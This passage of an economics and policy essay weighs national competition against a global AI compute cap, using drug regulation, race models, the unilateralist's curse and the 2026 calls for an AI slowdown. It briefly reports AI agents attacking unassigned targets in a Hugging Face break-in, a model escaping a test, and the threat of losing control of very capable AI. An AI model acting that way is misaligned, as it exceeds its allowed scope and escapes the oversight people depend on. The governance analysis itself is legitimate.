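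Comparison with Britain also helped economists measure the law's effect on research. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. Something else therefore caused much of the American decline, though the law probably made it worse. Without the British figures, economists could easily have blamed the law for all of it.

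Caution sometimes protected patients. British doctors began prescribing the heart drug practolol in 1970, but American regulators never approved it. The drug damaged some patients' eyes and blinded a few of them, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

The thalidomide case shows how agencies use each other's experience. Frances Kelsey was already asking for more data when she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had suffered nerve damage after taking the drug in Britain, where it was allowed. The letter gave her a reason to keep refusing approval.

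Comparison with other countries also helped change American drug policy. By the 1980s critics of the "drug lag" could cite years of foreign evidence, and AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers. Hardly any patients had moved abroad, and the change came mostly from discovery, through the foreign evidence, and voice, through the protests. For drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a median review time of 322 days in the United States and 366 at the European agency.

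### The case against a global technology authority

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applied these ideas to AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (June 2023). He argues that requiring permission in advance prevents the trial and error through which people learn to use a technology safely. He blames regulation for cutting this learning short in nuclear power and aviation. He prefers "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies try different approaches and copy the best. His model is the internet, whose engineers worked by "running code and rough consensus".

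Most of Thierer's case, however, concerns feasibility and repression. He doubts that China, Russia or the United States would accept a ban, and he fears that enforcing one would require surveillance of laboratories everywhere. He also expects "innovation arbitrage", in which developers move to whichever country treats them best. Brennan and Buchanan praised this kind of exit as a check on governments. Thierer uses it mainly to argue that controls will fail, but a defender of a cap would use it to argue that the cap should be worldwide, because if developers can escape any national safety rule, good rules will fail along with bad ones.

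Thierer compares current fears to Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government controlled all major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. This is a fair warning against overconfident predictions, but survival alone doesn't show whether the risk was low or humanity was lucky, and governments did agree on treaties that limited nuclear weapons. Thierer would accept an international AI body, modeled on the nuclear agency, that promotes voluntary standards, but he objects to an authority with the power to impose bans.

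The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* ranks three harms of world government. Reduced diversity is the most likely and least severe, the end of emigration is worse, and global tyranny is the worst but least likely. An essay in Law & Liberty extends the argument to treaties, because uniform norms also interfere with each nation's search for better ones. It recommends that the United States promote only international rules that strengthen competition, such as free trade and free speech.

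Countries often adopt similar rules, which is a problem for the theory of jurisdictional competition. In *The World Forager Elite*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson asks how American regulation could have held back nuclear power and aircraft when dozens of other countries were free to do better. He finds similar rules nearly everywhere on radio spectrum, human cloning and prediction markets. In early 2020, he writes, health authorities around the world dropped their earlier plans and adopted lockdowns together. He argues that elites in all countries talk to each other and form a consensus, which regulators follow because they would be blamed much more for a failure if they had deviated from it. As a result, he concludes, policy varies more over time than between places, and the world experiments far too little.

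Hanson overstates how uniform countries' policies are. Sweden refused a general lockdown, Britain deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021 to study it, and France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power while Germany has closed its last reactors. Still, if he is even roughly right, the ten policies in the earlier calculation are far from independent. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten would be expected to beat the average by only 0.49 standard deviations, which is less than the expected lead of the best of two independent policies.

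This weakens the case against a global authority, since a formal rule removes little variety if countries already have similar policies. It also suggests why Hanson fears such an authority. Sweden could break with an informal consensus and face only bad press, but a country that broke MIRI's proposed treaty could face sanctions or an attack.

Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that weak governments left much of life to competition, which weeded out cultures that worked badly. Better government could remove that pressure and let a society decline for longer. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a world government that is good at pleasing its residents and preventing rivals from arising while its population dwindles to nothing. In 2026 he returned to the danger of lasting global control in posts on an AI pause. Yet he thinks a very competent government with the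 right long-term goal might be just what humanity needs, so his objection depends heavily on who sets the goal.

A treaty that sets a single limit on AI training is far from the government Hanson describes. Under such a treaty, countries could no longer compare places that allow very large training runs with places that don't. A country that allowed them might show everyone else that the fears were exaggerated, or that they were justified. If they were justified, the amount of harm would depend on whether Brandeis's condition held.

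## Does competition between jurisdictions work when one experiment can harm everyone?

The economists who built the case for jurisdictional competition knew that it depended on harm staying local. Tiebout assumed that no town's services help or hurt another town, but he gave examples where this is false, such as when a town benefits from its neighbor spraying trees against Dutch elm disease or suffers from its neighbor enforcing the law badly. He thought such problems were smaller in practice because similar suburbs tend to be next to each other. But the main AI powers are not alike, and a computer attack reaches distant countries as easily as neighboring ones.

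Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralization theorem rests on this condition. According to *Optimal fiscal federalism*, he saw a federation as a balance between two inefficiencies. A central government provides the same service everywhere even though people in different places want different things, while local governments ignore the benefits and harms that cross their borders. If no benefits or harms cross borders, local choice is better.

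An invented example shows how large a spillover has to be to reverse this. Two countries pay for safety inspections of AI systems. A unit of inspection at home is worth 2 to the first country and 6 to the second, and g units cost a country g²/2. Each country values a unit of inspection abroad at a share s of a unit at home. If each considers only its own people, the first buys 2 units and the second buys 6. A central authority that counts everyone's benefits but must set one level for both countries buys 4(1 + s) units in each.

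| Spillover share s | Joint net benefit, each country chooses | Joint net benefit, one central level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 44 | 64 |

The central authority does better once s exceeds about 0.31. It would do even better if it could set a different level for each country, but it would then face the knowledge problem of finding out how much each one values inspection.

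*Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that a larger spillover can favor local choice rather than central control when local governments would spend more on a service than a central one would, because residents also benefit more from what their neighbors provide. This could apply to AI safety research, which helps other countries once it is published. It does not apply to a dangerous AI system, because the spillover harms other countries.

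### Weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine:

- The supply may be the total of all contributions. Each ton of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting slows global warming by about the same amount.
- Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe.
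- Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. Hirshleifer imagined an island ringed by dikes, where the sea comes in over the lowest one.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, applied these categories to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Barrett treated "mutual restraint", where states must refrain from an act such as testing nuclear weapons, as a separate category.

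AI safety combines different kinds of public good. Research on making systems safe is close to a best-shot good because one good method could serve every developer in the world, so ten competing research programs are clearly better than one. The amount of AI-assisted fraud depends roughly on countries' total effort to stop it. But whether anybody builds a system that escapes human control depends on the least careful developer with enough compute to build one. A compute cap is meant to prevent anyone from building such a system, so the weakest-link rule fits it best.

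The weakest-link rule reverses the best-of-ten calculation. If ten countries independently decide how careful their developers must be, the strictest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the laxest 1.54 below it. Every country can copy the best medical rules, but a weakest-link danger exposes them all to the laxest country's choice until that country changes its rules.

Two things make this weakest-link problem less severe. A country with few advanced chips cannot be the weakest link, however lax its laws. Careful developers may also have AI systems strong enough to contain a careless developer's system. Safety would then be what economists call a "weaker-link" public good, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others also count.

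Opponents of a global authority can also point out that countries have good reason to supply weakest-link goods without one, just as an islander who neglects his dike floods his own house. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people in experiments relied on others' contributions least for weakest-link goods and most for best-shot goods. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can sustain mutually beneficial, self-enforcing arrangements for weaker-link goods. This argument is harder to apply to AI because a country that lets its developers skip precautions may gain a commercial or military lead, while a low dike gives its owner no advantage over his neighbors.

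### Ten experiments and ten judgments

Suppose ten countries each allow an AI experiment that has a 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If each country allows one such experiment a year for ten years, the chance rises to 63%.

This calculation assumes that the experiments take place. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, asked how often somebody will start a project that nobody should. In their model, any one of N actors can start a project that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the project's value with some independent error. If the project is harmful and each actor has a chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

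1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful action, the chance that at least one takes it is 65%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the actors are not too optimistic on average, but the most optimistic one decides for all. For example, many people in Australia could have imported wild rabbits in 1859, but one landowner, Thomas Austin, brought in a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

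National laws do not solve the problem when a project affects the whole world because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, the nation that judges the project most favorably is the most likely to allow it. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move to a country with fewer restrictions. That would make the problem worse, since the riskiest projects would tend to end up under the government least worried about them.

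Replacing the ten with a single regulator who is wrong as often as each of them would cut the chance of a wrong approval from 65% to 10%. A majority vote among the ten would cut it to about 1 in 6,800 if their errors are independent, because at least six would have to make the same mistake. The curse is therefore a better argument for pooling many judgments than for relying on one regulator.

Requiring every government to agree would create the opposite problem, because any one of them could block a good project. If each of ten governments has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project dangerous, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 65%. MIRI's draft treaty requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so the same error rate would block 19% of harmless runs.

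The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that thoughtful actors would do better than the formula suggests. Someone who sees that nobody else has acted should consider that the others may have had good reasons not to. Take 15 actors who are each right 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgment, a harmful project goes ahead in 99% of cases. If each allows for the chance of being the only optimist, they act on a favorable judgment only about 15% of the time. A harmful project then goes ahead in 43% of cases, which is still high if the result would be a disaster, and a good project is missed in 18%. A majority vote would be wrong in less than 2% of cases, whether the project was harmful or good. Some actors do seem to reason this way. The essay cites evidence that firms in American federal auctions allow for the similar danger of overbidding.

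*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many people in history were right to act alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands. It adds that societies already discourage dissenters in many ways, so a further norm of deference would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. In an early version of their paper, they admitted that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and defenders of Europe's division into many states often cite his escape from censorship. But most of these cases were safe to try, as doctors would have lost only a little time if Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing.

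### When is the variety worth the danger?

Let q be the chance that one experiment causes a worldwide disaster, L the loss if it does, and G(n) the expected gain from copying the best of n independent results. If the world can recover from the disaster, n experiments are better than one when

G(n) − G(1) > [(1 − q) − (1 − q)^n] × L

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and each of ten experiments has a 1% chance of causing one. Running all ten instead of one adds $856 billion to the expected loss. If the best of the ten rules is worth $50 billion a year more than an average rule, the gain covers the added loss in about 17 years, ignoring interest, and people willing to wait that long might accept the risk.

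If the world cannot recover, the disaster also ends every future benefit, including those of the better rule. Let W be the value of the future without any gain from experiments. Then n experiments are better than one when

(1 − q)^n × [W + G(n)] > (1 − q) × [W + G(1)]

If each experiment carries a 1% risk of ending everything, ten of them now have to make the whole future 9.5% more valuable to be justified. World output is very roughly $110 trillion a year, so measured by output, the better rule must be worth more than $10 trillion a year. The $50 billion rule would justify ten experiments only if each had less than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending everything. The acceptable risk is even lower than that, because output leaves out the value of the lives lost.

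Other countries learned from the terrible mistake of thalidomide and tightened their rules, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

These conditions apply only to experiments that add danger. A country that tries a stricter rule than its neighbors adds no danger, though the rule may have other drawbacks. The argument against variety therefore applies only to countries with rules more permissive than some common limit.

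### Races

Careful investors would wait before making a choice they could not undo, and they would wait longer the more damage a mistake would do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race can eliminate this caution. Suppose a developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and a rival will release an equally risky one if the developer holds back. The developer faces the same 10% risk either way, so its decision depends only on the prize for being first, not on the size of the disaster.

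*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety n teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
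3. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses the level of safety that is best for it given what the others do. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table uses this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

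| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

More competing teams make disaster more likely because each has less chance of winning safely. Information about how the teams compare also makes it more likely, because a team that learns it is barely ahead has to drop precautions to stay in front. But if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own, adding teams can lower the danger, since the winner will probably be skilled enough to win while taking precautions. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger. With five teams that know only their own skill, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 44%.

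Knowing who is ahead tempts rivals to cut corners, but knowing that a rival has stopped lets them stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can each permanently stop development. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too. If each learns of the other's stopping only after a delay, both may race until disaster strikes, and they always do if they trust each other too little. On this account, rivals may need reliable inspectors more than an authority that directs them.

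Opponents of a global limit can find more support in a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If going beyond what is safe is dangerous enough, the firms do not race forever, even without a government. If the danger is low, they race, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder when progress is secret. But the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, so a danger too small to restrain them could still be far too large for everyone else.

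Gan (2026) quantifies this gap in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, each of three labs gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The racing labs go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses all human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. Under a common rule on research spending, the three labs take 69 months and the chance is 6%. A single lab that slows down achieves much less than a common rule. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed.

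Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario, so these figures are weak evidence of the actual danger. The common rule in his model is also the one that is best for the labs. It leaves out what customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years, a loss that officials cannot see, according to the knowledge objection. Gan also found that labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But real labs publish late and keep secrets, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

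Applied to countries instead of labs, these models directly challenge the competition objection, the argument that rivalry makes governments behave better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Mistakes by a single authority

A world regulator's mistakes also affect everyone. If it wrongly approves a dangerous method, developers in every country may use it, and if it wrongly bans a good one, nobody can use it. If ten regulators each wrongly rejected 10% of good projects, and their errors were independent, all ten would reject the same good project only once in ten billion cases.

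Suppose 50 of 100 proposed projects are harmful. A single regulator lets through 5 of the harmful projects and blocks 5 of the good ones. Ten independent regulators let through about 33 harmful projects and block almost no good ones. They therefore allow about 28 more harmful projects and 5 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if a harmful project does less than about a fifth as much damage as a good one does good. Many consumer products meet that condition, because people soon stop buying a bad one and may use a good one for decades, but a project that could end civilization does not.

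The 9.6% figure may also be too high, because experiments can share risks. If ten countries train similar systems by the same method, the method may be dangerous everywhere or nowhere, and the combined risk could be as low as 1%. If half of each experiment's risk comes from a shared cause and half from local causes, the combined risk is about 5.4%. But ten countries that all use one method don't learn much more than one country would, so the lower risk helps the case for variety less than it seems to.

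Others think a catastrophe is very unlikely. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records and 3% among AI specialists. If the 0.38% is spread evenly over ten independent experiments, the best of the ten rules would have to be worth about $380 billion a year more than an average rule to justify the danger. That is quite possible for a technology as important as AI. At 3%, the difference would have to be about $3 trillion a year. So people who agree about the logic can still disagree about a cap if their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten.

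### Ostrom's alternative to a central authority

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that people often manage shared resources without a central authority or private owners. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Such arrangements lasted where users made their own rules, watched one another and punished a first offense lightly. Her husband Vincent Ostrom had used the word "polycentric" in a 1961 paper with Tiebout and Robert Warren to describe city regions with many independent centers of decision. She later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that towns and countries need not wait for a world treaty to act, because people who burn less fuel save money and breathe cleaner air.

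*Governing Hyperobjects* extends her approach to AI. It argues that AI is too large and spread out for any regulator to see as a whole, and that communities should build shared rules into the technology, for example with programs that carry out agreements automatically. This might work well among developers who want to cooperate, but the essay doesn't explain how it would stop a developer who refuses.

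Ostrom's evidence counts against the assumption that only a central authority can protect a shared resource, but it is weaker evidence on catastrophic AI risk. Climate change depends on total emissions, so half the world's effort achieves something like half the result. If the least careful actor can cause a catastrophe, however, restraint by half the world may achieve very little. Villagers in Törbel could count cows, and they could begin with a small fine because one extra cow did not ruin the pasture. Inspectors can count chips, but even a first offense in AI could be catastrophic. Ostrom also found that large systems needed several layers of organization, and a body with one worldwide task could be one of those layers.

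### Which AI harms cross borders?

The argument that jurisdictional competition fails when harms cross borders applies to only some AI harms. A hospital's AI system that misreads scans injures patients in the country that approved it, but a developer who lets an AI system help someone design a virus endangers people everywhere.

| Harm | Where it falls | Does competition between rules work? |
|---|---|---|
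| Biased decisions on jobs, loans or benefits | Mostly at home | Yes |
| Errors in medical or legal advice | Mostly at home, if the service needs local approval | Yes |
| Fake intimate images | On victims anywhere | Partly |
| Fraud and computer attacks | Often abroad | Partly; countries need to help each other |
| Help with making a pandemic virus | Worldwide | Poorly |
| Loss of control over a very capable system | Worldwide, perhaps permanently | No |

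Some harms to third parties can be dealt with without a global rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm the victims and not the company whose system made the images. A government can correct this when the victims and the company are within its borders. When the company is abroad, the government can block the service or ask the company's government for help. If one country's law is mistaken, other countries are still free to adopt a better one.

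The last two rows are the hard cases, and the same model may belong in several rows. A country can regulate the model's use in hospitals without affecting anyone else, but the danger from training it crosses borders. A compute cap deals with that danger by stopping the training, so it also removes the medical uses, for which countries could safely have tried different rules.

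## Do international regulatory agreements act as cartels?

A cartel is a group of rival sellers who agree to produce less or charge more. Some critics think governments act like a cartel when they agree on common taxes or regulations, and that established companies help them because the rules hurt smaller rivals more. A regulatory cartel is an agreement among governments, or among firms acting through governments, that suppresses competition between rules or between producers. This criticism matters for AI because several people calling for common limits run the leading AI companies.

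### Governments that agree not to compete

The argument comes from public choice and has five steps:

1. Taxpayers and companies that can move limit what any one government can impose on them.
2. Governments that want more revenue or control therefore gain if they all impose the same thing.
3. Each could gain even more by undercutting the others, so the agreement needs monitoring and penalties.
4. An international organization can provide both, and voters pay little attention to it.
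5. Established companies support common rules that cost their rivals more than themselves.

Roland Vaubel, a German economist, set out much of this argument in *A Public Choice Approach to International Organization* (1986). He argued that international bodies help politicians collude and let them hand over "dirty work", meaning unpopular measures they don't want to be blamed for. Voters monitor these bodies poorly because a single voter has almost no influence on them and finding out what they do takes effort.

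An invented example shows both what countries gain by colluding and why each is tempted to cheat. Two countries tax the profits of companies that can move between them. If one country charges t percent and the other u percent, the first has 100 − t − 2(t − u) billion dollars of profit to tax. The formula subtracts t because some business disappears when taxed, and 2(t − u) because some moves to the country with the lower rate.

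| | Tax rates | Revenue, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Each country picks its own best rate | 25% and 25% | $18.75 and $18.75 |
| They agree on the rate that raises most | 50% and 50% | $25 and $25 |
| One then undercuts the other | 33.3% and 50% | $33.3 and $8.3 |

The agreement raises revenue by a third and shrinks the taxed business by a third. An agreement not to compete harms the public only where the competition was benefiting them. If the governments waste the extra money, the public loses. But if residents wanted hospitals that their government could not afford while it competed for companies, the agreement helps them. The same figures could describe safety rules, with strictness in place of the tax rate.

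### Why established companies like some rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that costs 100 million customers a dollar each can bring ten companies $10 million each. The companies will lobby for it, and hardly any customers will bother to resist. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938. He also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railroads mostly carried goods over short distances, because trucks threatened those railroads most.

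Companies can gain from rules that raise their own costs if those rules burden their competitors more. Suppose an AI law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained in 1983 why such rules often have sincere supporters as well. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because they sold more when the shops were closed. The bootleggers did not have to argue for the ban publicly because the Baptists did. Yandle's theory is most useful for explaining the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal power plants to install equipment that removes sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal from the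 West. Environmentalists wanted clean air, but mining interests in the East, where coal contains more sulfur, had good reason to prefer this expensive way of reducing pollution.

### Bank capital

Bank regulation was an early international case for economists. A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from 12 rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets by the end of 1992, with safer assets counting for less.

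Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital was meant to shift income from foreign banks, above all Japanese ones, to American banks. Officials said the accord would make banks safer and competition fairer. In Oatley and Nabors's account, American voters wanted stricter rules for banks after Latin American governments stopped repaying their loans in 1982, but American banks feared losing business to Japanese rivals that held less capital. Politicians could satisfy both groups by making foreign banks obey the same rule. In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard, and other countries then had to worry that their banks would lose access to New York and London.

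They make a good case about what American politicians wanted, but governments that design a rule to hurt a rival also have a knowledge problem. The accord did not immediately hurt Japanese banks. John Wagster studied bank share prices around the negotiations and found in 1996 that shareholders of Japanese banks had gained about 32%. Japan had won the right to count part of the unrealized gains on banks' shareholdings as capital, and Tokyo share prices were soaring. When prices crashed in 1990, this concession left Japanese banks short of capital.

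Roberta Romano of Yale Law School was more worried about uniformity than about who gained. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), she argued that common rules led banks everywhere to follow similar strategies, so a mistake in the rules could endanger them all at once. The 1988 Basel accord required $8 million of capital for $100 million of business loans but only $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages. From 2001 American regulators required $1.6 million if the mortgages were packaged as securities with a top credit rating, and the second Basel accord of 2004 set the same requirement for such securities. Banks in America and Europe bought large amounts of them and lost heavily together when American house prices fell.

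Canadian banks fared much better in the crisis under the same accord, partly because Canada also limited their total borrowing. The accord set only a minimum, so countries could add protections of their own. For AI, Romano's argument counts more against a list of approved training methods, such as the one in MIRI's draft, than against a compute cap. If every developer used a listed method with a hidden flaw, all their models would share it, whereas a cap leaves the choice of method to developers.

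### The minimum corporate tax

The global minimum tax comes closer to the agreement in the invented example. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational companies with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a company earns $100 million in Bermuda and pays nothing there, its home country can collect up to $15 million. If the home country does not join, other countries where the company operates can collect the tax instead. A tax haven therefore gains little by undercutting the minimum, and Bermuda introduced its own 15% tax on such companies in 2025.

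The arrangement looks a lot like a cartel because it sets a price floor and penalizes undercutting, even by countries that never joined. It has also had trouble with its strongest member, as cartels usually do. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries that applied it to American firms. The other G7 members conceded that June. In January 2026 the wider group agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the main top-up taxes, on the ground that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. Countries may still charge these companies 15% on profits earned within their borders.

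Defenders reply that much tax competition moves profits on paper without moving any factories or jobs. In those cases, a low rate in one country does harm by taking revenue from another without creating anything. The agreement also exempts some profit in proportion to a company's payroll and physical assets, so governments can still compete for real business. The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that hosts the negotiations, expected the tax to raise $155–192 billion a year before the American exemption. Whether that revenue would be good for the public depends on how governments would spend it.

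### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI companies in democracies should set common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

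In most industries, proposing that rivals improve their products more slowly would mean proposing a cartel. Amodei wrote that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is also what a cartel offers its members. But a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, so a sincere safety campaigner would also ask for coordination.

Amodei's critics doubted his motive, his plan or both. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Tosin Akintola argued that executives who wanted to slow down could do so themselves. He also questioned Amodei's plan to place neutral outside evaluators in each company. Amodei had taken the idea from banking, where such inspectors work for the government, and Akintola could not imagine a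 politically neutral agency in today's Washington. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, likewise told AI leaders to look for solutions in their own companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026), objected to the slowdown itself, arguing that there are better ways to reduce risks than shutting down innovation.

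Acting alone would avoid any suspicion of a cartel, but Gan's model of racing labs suggests it would probably achieve much less than a common rule.

The writer Cory Doctorow made the most detailed version of the cartel charge in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He started from the fact that customers can switch chatbots almost instantly. When Anthropic released a major update, he wrote, OpenAI's best customers left for Claude practically overnight. Each company must therefore keep paying for new models and never gets to profit from the old ones. A pact to stop developing new models would save them all, he argues, but it would be illegal and would leave the market to downloadable Chinese models, which were then about four months behind. Doctorow thinks talk of superintelligence solves both problems because it could lead the government to permit the pact and ban the Chinese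 models. He cites earlier collusion in the industry, including a secret agreement among technology companies not to hire one another's engineers.

Doctorow gives a plausible account of why the companies might want a slowdown even if there were no danger. But a pause in new models would not stop them from competing on price. Customers could still switch, and they would have more reason to choose the cheapest model if models barely improved. To raise profits, the companies would probably also need an agreement on prices or a ban on cheap rivals. Doctorow also treats the danger as hype, but he cannot establish that by explaining the companies' motives.

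### The lawsuit and the antitrust waiver

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain competition. As Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint consists almost entirely of public statements and contains no secret emails or minutes. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want an injunction and triple damages. They do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns.

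A sincere concern for safety may be a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that people who think competition is harmful in their industry should take that argument to Congress. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. Their best evidence may be a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though companies can share safety research without promising to slow down.

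The plaintiffs told the court that they did not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accepted that the companies could ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A victory for them would therefore stop a private pact but not a law or a treaty. Amodei's sequel of 30 November mostly keeps to what the plaintiffs accepted, since it proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and describes steps Anthropic has taken unilaterally.

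In September he had also asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, from the legal news service Law360. A narrow waiver would let companies tell one another how a model had escaped from a test, while a broad exemption might also let them agree on release dates.

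Most of official Washington was hostile to the exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The two requests are compatible if companies want to coordinate while they wait for a law, but a good law would make the exemption largely unnecessary. The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. Trump had asked why the companies wanted regulation that would bankrupt them if the government enforced it strongly. He was talking about regulation and his officials about an exemption, but the two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because companies shrewd enough to shut out rivals are unlikely to seek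 rules that would ruin them.

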